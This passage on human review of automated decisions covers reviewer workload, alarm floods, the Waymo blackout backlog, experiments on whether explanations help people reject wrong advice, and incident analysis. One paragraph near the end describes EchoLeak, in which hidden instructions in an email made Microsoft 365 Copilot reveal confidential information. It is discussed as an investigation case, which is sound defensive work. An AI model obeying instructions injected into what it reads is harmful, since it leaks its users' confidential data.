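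Designers tend to neglect telling reviewers what information the system lacked. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. It classes 49 as decision support and 23 as explaining the machine's recommendations, but only three deal with the limits of a decision aid. One of the three, from NASA, requires the aid to notify the operator when a problem is beyond its capability. The depot's planner could not meet that requirement because it has no data on floors, so the designers have to write the warning themselves. They also have to choose when it appears, since a reviewer who reads "no floor data" 200 times a day will soon stop reading it. Showing it only in wet weather, or only for aisles near the outside doors, would help.

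A reviewer needs to know how much time is left to decide, which can be much shorter than the time until something goes wrong. In an example by Marot and colleagues, a grid operator starts work at 7:00 with forecasts of trouble in one area at 8:30 and in another at 9:00. The only remedy for the first problem is preventive, and the operator has just a couple of minutes to decide on it. A screen that displayed "90 minutes until overload" would be accurate but dangerously misleading. EASA's timing objectives ask for information before an action, but meeting them does not by itself ensure that the reviewer is given this deadline.

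The last item matters because reviewers are sometimes busy. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) discusses automated ports that lose contact with their supervisors. Many systems then halt, wait or follow a fixed protocol, any of which can go badly if ships keep arriving or the weather gets worse. Vehicle 7 waits because the depot runs at level five, where the machine needs agreement before it acts. At level six, it would take the longer aisle if nobody replied, whether or not there was a puddle.

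### Two hundred and forty exceptions in a shift

The notice for vehicle 7 has fewer than 90 words, but reading it all takes about 20 seconds. That leaves about ten seconds to check the camera and decide, and the reviewer still has the rest of the shift to work.

Suppose a reviewer receives 240 exceptions in an eight-hour shift and spends an average of 90 seconds on each, including the decision and the log entry. The work takes six hours. If a longer explanation adds 45 seconds of reading to each case, the work takes nine hours, and the reviewer ends the shift with about 27 exceptions unopened.

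Even six hours is less comfortable than it sounds, because exceptions do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the reviewer is already busy when three out of four of them appear. Queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer opens one:

W = ρS / 2(1 − ρ)

Here S is the time each exception takes, assumed constant, and ρ is the share of the shift the reviewer spends on exceptions. With S at 90 seconds and ρ at 0.75, the average wait is 135 seconds, more than four times what vehicle 7 allows. If each exception took 60 seconds, a third less, ρ would fall to 0.5 and the average wait would fall by more than three quarters, to 30 seconds.

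Reviewers should therefore see a short explanation first, with detail on request. For vehicle 7, the first line might read "Longer aisle 60 seconds, short aisle 70 on average; no floor data; waits if unanswered." If the reviewer spends 45 seconds reading further detail for one exception in ten, that adds only 18 minutes to the shift. An investigator will want much more detail, but can read it later. Marot and colleagues similarly recommend that a grid assistant interrupt less often and use fewer words when the situation is tense.

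Grouping saves more time when many exceptions have one cause. Late in the afternoon, a lorry breaks down at the exit of the short aisle, and the rule flags 60 long routes in an hour. Reviewing them one by one would take 90 minutes, while approving detours around the lorry as a group might take five. But the system has to group the exceptions by cause, not just by trigger, because one of the 60 vehicles may be taking a long route for an unrelated reason, which a blanket approval would hide. A wrong decision about the group would also affect up to 60 routes.

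Raising the limit from 40% to, say, 80% shortens the queue immediately, but nobody sees the bad routes that no longer trigger a flag. Reviewers can find some of these by checking a random sample of unflagged decisions. Checking 20 a shift, at three minutes each, takes an hour. If 1% of unflagged decisions are bad, one shift's sample has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and 20 shifts' samples have a 98% chance. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance after 20 shifts is 33%. Such audits can reveal a common fault within weeks, but they are a poor way to find rare ones, and they come too late to stop a particular vehicle.

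### Alarm floods

Process plants have dealt with this problem for longer. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups and analysed results from 87. The first group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by importance, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI assistant as well.

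Ranking made no significant difference to errors in the two scenarios without a flood of alarms. In the third, where the reactor was at risk of overheating and there was a flood of alarms, the group with ranked alarms made significantly fewer errors. Both groups had about the same number of alarms, which suggests that ranking helped people choose what to deal with. However, the group without ranking set the cooling closer to the value in the procedure. Comparing the two groups also involved about thirty statistical tests, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance. The result for errors needs to be repeated with working operators.

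Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* that people without ranked alarms used trial and error to find the critical one. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none managed to. Telling people to ignore other notices may therefore be a poor substitute for removing them from the screen.

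The AI assistant often repeated the on-screen procedures. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the assistant. One participant trying to close a window hit the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. A depot could cause the same problems by wording the same advice in two ways or making its "approve" and "reject" buttons look alike.

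### A grid assistant with a limited number of alarms

Ranking alarms doesn't determine when to send them. Power-grid researchers have tried leaving that to the planner, as in the low-confidence design that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe. For *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) ran a competition in which programs controlled a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks. An opponent program disconnected a power line about once a day. The competing programs could alert an imaginary operator to predicted trouble and specify which of three areas it would affect.

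The organisers gave each program a budget of operator attention, capped at three units. Each alarm used one unit, and a program regained 1.5 units for each day without alarms. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, with 35 minutes as the ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would not be selective enough. A program lost a third of the points if it named the wrong area.

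The best program avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid warning before five of the eight blackouts it failed to prevent. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the test. Most of its alarms did not precede a blackout, although some may have pointed to real trouble that the program then fixed. The runner-up sent more alarms and gave valid warnings before only four of its eight blackouts.

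When a line became overloaded, the winning program first searched up to four steps ahead for actions that would relieve it, and sent an alarm only if it found none. This made its alarms far more informative than a plain overload warning, because operators also learned that the program had found no remedy.

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when attached to a program that never acted, but in only ten when attached to a more capable program. The capable program fixed many overloads itself, so alarms about them wasted attention, and its remaining failures had more complicated causes. Organisations that improve a planner should therefore expect to rewrite its flagging rules, since the old ones will increasingly flag problems that the planner can solve.

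No human operators took part, and the organisers chose the size of the attention budget. The competition shows that software can limit its alarms and still give some useful warnings, but not that a person with 35 minutes' notice would have prevented the blackouts.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) writes that answers usually come promptly and that the first hours of the power cut passed without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service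 at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates how many the backlog caused.

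According to the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The dispatchers knew which cars were in the way, but they were stuck on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although having the cars wait for an answer was also a design decision. Waymo says it added the confirmations out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. The depot would have the same trouble if it doubled its fleet and kept its rules, because its 240 exceptions would become 480, or 12 hours of work in an eight-hour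 shift.

Waymo (2026) later disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the same number had been working in December, and all 829 cars had requested help at once, each assistant would have had about 12 requests. At 30 seconds each, the last cars would have waited about six minutes, even if no other cars requested help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out whether a company has enough assistants.

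Waymo's remedies resemble grouping by cause. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Staff therefore make one decision about the region instead of hundreds about single junctions. They need to make that decision carefully because a wrong mark would affect every car there.

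Once the requests are grouped, someone still has to work out which car should move first. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so clearing a street could mean releasing them in a particular order. An assistant who sees only one car and its question cannot work out that order. In a jam like this, the notice would also have to show which other vehicles are waiting for that car to move.

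## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Human factors researchers have run many experiments in which people receive explanations along with advice that is sometimes wrong. In most of the experiments that measured acceptance and rejection separately, explanations helped people accept good advice but made little difference to how often they rejected bad advice.

### Hits, correct rejections and d′

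Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 recommendations, of which 750 are right and 250 are wrong. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 80% of the right recommendations and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and still rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 600 | 675 |
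| Wrong advice rejected | 150 | 150 |
| Right outcomes in total | 750 | 825 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.51 |

With explanations, the reviewer gets 75 more outcomes right but still accepts 100 wrong recommendations. If the organisation employs the reviewer mainly to stop bad decisions, it has gained nothing from the explanations. Without them, the reviewer got 750 outcomes right, the same number as someone who approved everything without looking.

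The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell right advice from wrong from how willing they are to agree. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25. A reviewer who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the reviewer is biased towards agreeing.

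The explanations in this example do help the reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If they had only made the reviewer more likely to accept any recommendation, correct rejections would have fallen to about 43% as hits rose to 90%. But all of the improvement was in accepting good recommendations. If hits had stayed at 80% and correct rejections had risen to 90%, the reviewer would still have reached 825 right outcomes, but would have accepted only 25 wrong recommendations. The depot would much prefer that, because rejecting a good route wastes about ten seconds and accepting a bad one could cause a collision. Total accuracy is the same in both cases, so an experiment has to report hits and correct rejections separately.

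### Two vehicles and 25 seconds

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly used a task that resembles the depot reviewer's. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and ease of detection. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's scores.

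A program called the Recommender suggested one of the two vehicles, and students had 25 seconds to accept the suggestion or choose the other. The researchers told them the program was "only reasonably reliable". It was right on 75% of missions, and after each mission the students learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one. The sparse display showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The fuller one added bar charts of the scores the Recommender had calculated, with symbols for the conditions it had considered and the amount it had added or subtracted for each. The sparse display roughly corresponds to the first level of Chen's transparency model, and the fuller one to all three levels.

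When the Recommender gave wrong advice, it had either missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. The fuller display showed both kinds of mistake, through a missing symbol or a number that did not match the map. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that students could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted an error.

About half the students also received information about the Recommender's confidence. The 64 who did not had these average results:

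| Measure | Sparse display | Fuller display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 91% | 0.70 |
| Correct rejections | 72% | 73% | Not significant |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.63 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 0.42 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.16 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.34 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

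With the fuller display, students decided faster, found the work slightly easier and trusted the Recommender more, but they accepted 27% of its wrong advice. Their overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86.5%, compared with 84% in practice missions without advice. The practice missions came first, when the students had the least experience, so the comparison probably makes the advice look more helpful than it was. When a recommender is wrong a quarter of the time, people may need the explanation to get any benefit from its advice.

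Surprisingly, the students rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though they could have found every mistake by comparing the chart with the map. Perhaps people treat a detailed display as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that, on a similar task, greater transparency led people to verify the advice less and did not make their decisions more accurate.

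More reliable automation may make this worse. In another experiment from the same laboratory, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a fuller display raised hits from 88% to 94% and left correct rejections unchanged. Among people with the fuller display, those using the more reliable aid rejected a smaller share of its wrong advice. This evidence is weak, because reliability had no significant effect on correct rejections across the whole experiment. It is still a concern for the depot, because its planner may be wrong once in a thousand decisions rather than once in four.

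*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six of the laboratory's experiments on this kind of task. On average, fuller displays increased hits, sensitivity, speed and trust, and lowered workload. They did not improve correct rejections, and they increased the bias towards agreeing. With six experiments, a chance result is unlikely, but one research group ran them all, using nearly the same task.

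### What confidence labels change

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right at those rates. A designer might expect students to examine the fuller display more closely when they saw the "somewhat" label, because the advice was then more likely to be wrong.

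Overall, the students with labels did no better than those without on any measure, though they did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of the wrong advice and accepted 87% of the right advice. When it was highly confident, they rejected 64% and accepted 91%. The labels considerably changed how readily students agreed (their bias), with an effect size of 1.01 on the sparse display and 0.72 on the fuller one. Students distinguished good advice from bad about equally well under both labels, with a d′ of 1.87 and 1.80.

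This is partly because even the somewhat confident advice was right more often than not, so a student who relied on the label alone should have accepted it every time. The label could help only by prompting a better check. Students spent longer on the less confident advice (12.0 seconds against 10.3), but they were no better at judging it, even with the fuller display.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy, and some pilots reported doing so. If there are only two options, a designer could get the same result by having the program recommend the other option whenever its confidence is low.

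A confidence figure can also do harm when the planner lacks important information. The depot's planner could give the longer aisle a high confidence figure because it has plenty of data on queues and none on wet floors. The students accepted 36% of the wrong advice labeled "highly confident", so a reviewer might well approve that route.

### Information without a recommendation

The recommendation itself may discourage checking. If so, reviewers might do better if they saw only the planner's analysis and chose the route themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. Each completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without. One group had no extra information, another had the system's final scores for each vehicle, and a third had the scores and the working behind them. After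 each mission, students in the last two groups had to state whether the information was accurate.

Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. They were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate without recommendations, at 94% against 93%. This small difference is statistically significant and fits the idea that people look more carefully when nobody has suggested an answer, but it doesn't justify the four-point drop in correct choices. Asking about accuracy after every mission may have made everyone more careful than usual, so the benefit of removing recommendations might be larger in ordinary work.

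When students also had recommendations, extra information raised their accuracy to 91%, a medium-sized improvement (0.50) over having no extra information. Without recommendations, it made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information helped only alongside recommendations, but their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the two effects did not differ significantly when compared directly.

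The most useful result for designers may be that showing the working saved time. Students with only the final scores took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, while those who also had the working took 15.7 seconds, a large effect (0.80). The depot's reviewer, who has only the totals −7 and −6, is in the same position as the slower group. Reviewers have to redo the sum to check a bare total, but they can compare the working with the map item by item. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

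### Detail on request and reminders to check

A short explanation with more detail on request makes sense for a reviewer with 240 exceptions in a shift. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested whether people ask for more detail at the right moments. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose between the sparse and fuller displays on some missions but not on others. The advice was right 80% of the time.

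Given the choice, students used the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never used it. In the first experiment, students asked for it more often on missions they had rated as difficult. They did not ask for it significantly more often on high-risk missions, where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

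Letting people choose whether to open the detail did not improve sensitivity or correct rejections in either experiment, but it did not clearly make them worse. Offering detail on request therefore seems a reasonable way to save reading time. However, people who open the detail when a case looks hard will tend to skip it when a case looks easy but the decision is wrong. An ordinary route through a puddle is one such case, which is another reason to keep the missing floor data on the first screen.

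Practice may matter too. In the second experiment, the fuller display made a difference to sensitivity among students who used it in their third block of missions (0.60), but not among those who used it in their first. An organisation that tests a new notice as soon as it is introduced could therefore underestimate it.

Raising the stakes has had mixed results. Loft and colleagues found that people checked more and rejected more wrong advice on high-risk missions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues raised the risk in the same way and found no effect on accuracy.

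In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, the system instructed participants to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. These reminders did not make their use of the advice more accurate, with or without greater transparency. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an earlier system that also gave cues only when it detected too much or too little trust, and that system improved team performance. The two systems used different tasks and cues, so it is unclear why only one worked. The depot's reviewer would not learn where to look from a general reminder to be careful.

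### Navigators, nuclear operators and pilots

Professionals may use explanations better than students because they know what a reasonable decision looks like. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

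More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Heavy traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but these displays made up for that. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what the system was going to do.

The students became faster with more explanation, while the navigators became slower. This may be because their tasks differed. Students had to work out which vehicle was better, and the charts saved them part of the calculation. Navigators only had to understand a plan, so the reasoning gave them more to read. They were asked to interpret the system, not to accept or reject its plans, so the experiment does not measure how often they would correctly reject one.

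*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested transparency with licensed operators on a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count it among the studies with experts that have generally supported transparency. They also cite it to warn that, although designers can readily make the automation of a single component transparent, doing so across a whole system can change operators' roles, tasks and teamwork, with unexpected effects on performance. In the depot, a clearer notice for vehicle 7 is a small change, but a screen that let one reviewer follow the whole fleet's plan might change who does what.

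A recent experiment with pilots had much less favourable results. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators performed several cockpit-like tasks at once. Automation could take over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. The display showed the automation's state and reasons in only some of the sessions.

The transparent displays increased workload, and aviators were worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next when they used them. Both effects were large (η² of 0.35 and 0.29, where 0.14 usually counts as large). Transparency did not significantly increase trust. Whether aviators could choose when to hand over a task mattered more. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the reasons only on request or in selected phases of flight.

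The aviators had to divide their attention between the display and other work, whereas the navigators could concentrate on the display. Reviewers at the depot have a queue of exceptions to work through, so on a busy afternoon they may be more like the aviators. But the aviators were handing tasks over, not judging recommendations, so the results do not show whether explanations would have helped them catch wrong advice.

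### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a review of 17 experimental studies that found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens as further support. But Rajabiyazdi pooled the results of ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

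These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose six of ten studies find that explanations raise accuracy by eight percentage points, and the other four find that they lower it by four points. A narrative reviewer can fairly report that most studies found a benefit. The average gain is 3.2 points, but if each study counts equally, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 8, so a statistician can't rule out an average of zero. The interval also includes a substantial gain, so the statistician can't conclude that explanations are useless either.

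The method cannot be the whole reason, because Sargent, Walters and Wickens also did a meta-analysis. The choice of studies and measures probably matters too. Better situation awareness does not necessarily mean better decisions, and total accuracy can rise while correct rejections stay the same.

Some measures cannot show whether people catch mistakes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a pair of collision-avoidance experiments, measured how often participants followed an aid's advice. They followed it more often than in an earlier experiment when researchers built a simple steering rule into the aid's calculations and told them about it. But this changed the advice as well as the instructions, so the explanation alone may not account for the increase, and following advice is only good when the advice is right. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*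 (2026) asked users whether their trust matched the system's performance but did not measure that performance, so someone who wrongly trusted the system could easily have answered yes.

The displays also differ greatly, even when researchers describe them in the same terms. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined experiments based on Chen's three levels. Designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within one display, and the results for performance, workload and trust were mixed. Bhaskara (2017) had earlier reviewed five studies in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* and found that explaining an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but that adding still more information made it worse in some experiments. In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human–computer interaction group,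 Rajabiyazdi also reported contradictory results from similar settings.

Results vary so much that an average is a poor guide to whether a particular notice will work. The depot would learn more by testing its own notice on replayed or simulated exceptions that include known mistakes. If reviewers reject 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, the margin of error on that 60% rate is about ten percentage points. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would take about 350 wrong recommendations for each version of the notice.

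### Explanations the experimenters wrote

In the Australian experiments, researchers programmed both the Recommender's mistakes and the displays that exposed them. If the Recommender missed the rain, its chart had no rain symbol. This design guaranteed that the chart accurately showed how the Recommender had reached its advice, even when the chart was wrong about the mission. Van de Merwe's team also designed the navigators' displays, after observing and interviewing 11 navigators and holding workshops with five.

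A post-hoc explanation of a learned planner is not guaranteed to be accurate. It might display the rain symbol even though the planner had ignored the rain, and a student who found the symbol would reasonably move on to the next item. These experiments used only accurate explanations, so they do not show what people do with explanations that software generates for a trained policy. This makes the results for correct rejections more discouraging, because students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice even when every mistake was on the screen. Less accurate explanations are unlikely to do better, but these experiments cannot show how much worse they would be.

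The students also had a map showing every relevant condition. The depot's reviewer often has no such independent source. If the planner has no floor data and there is no camera on the aisle, the reviewer has nothing to check the explanation against, even if it is perfectly faithful.

Rajabiyazdi ran an experiment closer to the depot's situation, in which 24 people used a machine-learning system to decide when equipment needed maintenance. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that giving a rationale for the system's output improved reliance or efficacy. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

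### Making a check worth the effort

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, and even some that are too simple, can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

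The paper reports that people trust automation too much when it is hard to verify, but also that they become less complacent when they put more effort into verifying it. The two findings are compatible if designers make each check easy and still get people to do it.

Theories of supervisory monitoring suggest that difficulty matters because people tend to look at information when they expect it to be worth the effort. Suppose one route in 100 is wrong and each wrong route delays the depot by ten minutes. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of six seconds per route, so it is worthwhile if it takes four seconds but not if it takes 15. If the planner improves until one route in 1,000 is wrong, the average saving falls to 0.6 seconds and even the four-second check seems like a waste of time. A possible collision would justify far more checking, but a reviewer who has never seen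 one may not take it into account.

The depot could make checking easier by putting a live picture of the longer aisle next to the "approve" button, so the reviewer does not have to find the right camera. But people may use the time saved to approve faster. In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display made mistakes easier to find, but with it students decided about a second sooner and rejected no more of the wrong advice.

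Romeo and Conti therefore favour explanations that prompt people to verify the advice independently. The depot's screen could ask "Is the floor dry?" beside the picture and require an answer before the reviewer can approve the route. This would direct attention to something the planner cannot detect, which a general reminder to be careful does not do. If each answer took five seconds, the question would add 20 minutes to a shift of 240 exceptions, and after a few hundred dry floors reviewers might answer without looking. The depot could test for this by including some pictures of wet floors in its replayed exceptions.

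## What does an incident investigator need that a reviewer does not?

A week after vehicle 7's trip, the depot's planner sent vehicle 12 by the longer aisle with a heavy load. The rule flagged the route, and a reviewer approved it after nine seconds. Near the far end, vehicle 4 drove out of a side bay. Vehicle 12 braked, slid across a wet patch and hit vehicle 4.

The investigator now has a very different job from the reviewer's:

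| | Reviewer | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should this vehicle take this route? | Why did the vehicles collide, and what would prevent it next time? |
| Time available | Half a minute | Days to months |
| Alternatives considered | The short aisle, or waiting | Other routes, and also other training, settings, sensors and working practices |
| Level of detail | One line, with more on request | Events second by second, software versions, the planner's history |
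| Standard of proof | Enough doubt to justify a short delay | Evidence that rules out rival explanations |
| Cost of a wrong explanation | One bad route approved or one good route rejected | The wrong repair to the whole fleet, with the real cause still there |

Reviewers and investigators need different standards of proof because their mistakes have different consequences. Rejecting the longer aisle loses about ten seconds. If a collision would stop the depot for an hour, a reviewer should reject the route even if the chance of a collision is only 0.3%. An investigator who retrained the planner because of a suspicion that weak would spend a lot of money and might introduce a new fault.

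The investigator also has to explain why the reviewer approved the plan, so the message on the reviewer's screen matters even if it was wrong. A message about congestion would be good evidence of why the reviewer agreed, even if congestion was not why the planner chose the aisle.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

An investigator needs a list of possible causes before testing any of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts these causes into three categories. The paper is about agents built on language models, which use tools such as web browsers, but most of its scheme also suits a planner.

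System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. A fault in any of these can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or missing information, are specific to the situation.

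Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did, and they come closest to the incident. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. These labels describe behaviour that an investigator can observe and don't imply that software has a human-like mind. System and contextual factors cause these errors, so an investigator who finds one should then look for the factors that caused it.

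For vehicle 12, the list might begin like this:

| Category | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| System: training | The planner trained only on dry floors |
| System: reward | It lost points for delay but none for passing close to other vehicles |
| System: scaffolding | The code that sets speed limits ignored the weight of the load |
| Context: information | A roof leak had wet the floor, and no sensor reported it |
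| Context: task | The load was unusually heavy |
| Cognitive: understanding | The planner forecast a normal 60-second trip |
| Cognitive: action | Vehicle 12 began braking too late to stop |

Some causes fit more than one category. The missing floor data could be a system factor, because the developers gave the planner no input for it, or a contextual one, because the building had no sensor. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps people find a remedy. Both categories are useful in the depot, because a new sensor would not help unless the planner could receive its readings.

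The scheme produces hypotheses, and testing them takes evidence that outsiders often lack. Ezell and colleagues show this with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential information. From public documents, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two errors might need different repairs. Activity logs and the model's written reasoning would help settle the question, although that reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action.

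The reviewer's nine-second approval has no obvious place in the table. Calling it part of the context would hide the decisions behind it, such as how many exceptions the depot gives each reviewer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation investigation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, covers these decisions better. Its four levels are organisational influence, supervision, working conditions and the unsafe act itself. The depot's investigator would benefit from using both schemes.

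### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

An investigator with a list of possible causes still has to find out which ones mattered. With a good simulator, they can remove one, run the trip again and see whether the vehicles still collide. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) develop this into a method for black-box controllers, whose inner workings the investigator cannot inspect. They point out that reproducing a failure and avoiding it require different explanations.

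Let S be all the removable elements of the scene, and let f(X) equal 1 if the same failure happens when only the elements in X are present. Then

- a set A is a sufficient explanation if f(A) = 1
- a set B is a necessary explanation if f(S without B) = 0

A sufficient explanation is a set of scene elements that reproduces the failure in an otherwise empty scene. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the full scene prevents the failure. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of either would have the same effect.

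Suppose vehicle 12 had four metres in which to stop, and the simulator gives these stopping distances:

| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 3 m | 5 m |
| Wet floor | 5 m | 8 m |

The wet floor and vehicle 4's crossing are sufficient for a collision, but so are the heavy load and the crossing. An investigator who stopped at the wet floor would recommend only keeping it dry, and the next heavily loaded vehicle could still crash. The wet floor and the heavy load together form a necessary explanation, because vehicle 12 stops in time only if the depot removes both. Removing vehicle 4 would also prevent the collision, but that explanation tells the investigator little, since any collision requires something to hit.

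Yaacov and colleagues give a similar example with a simulated car that hits obstacle 6 on a track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. The crash therefore still happens if only obstacle 3 is removed, but removing both 1 and 3 prevents it. The word "necessary" can mislead here because a failure may have several necessary explanations, and removing any one of them prevents the failure.

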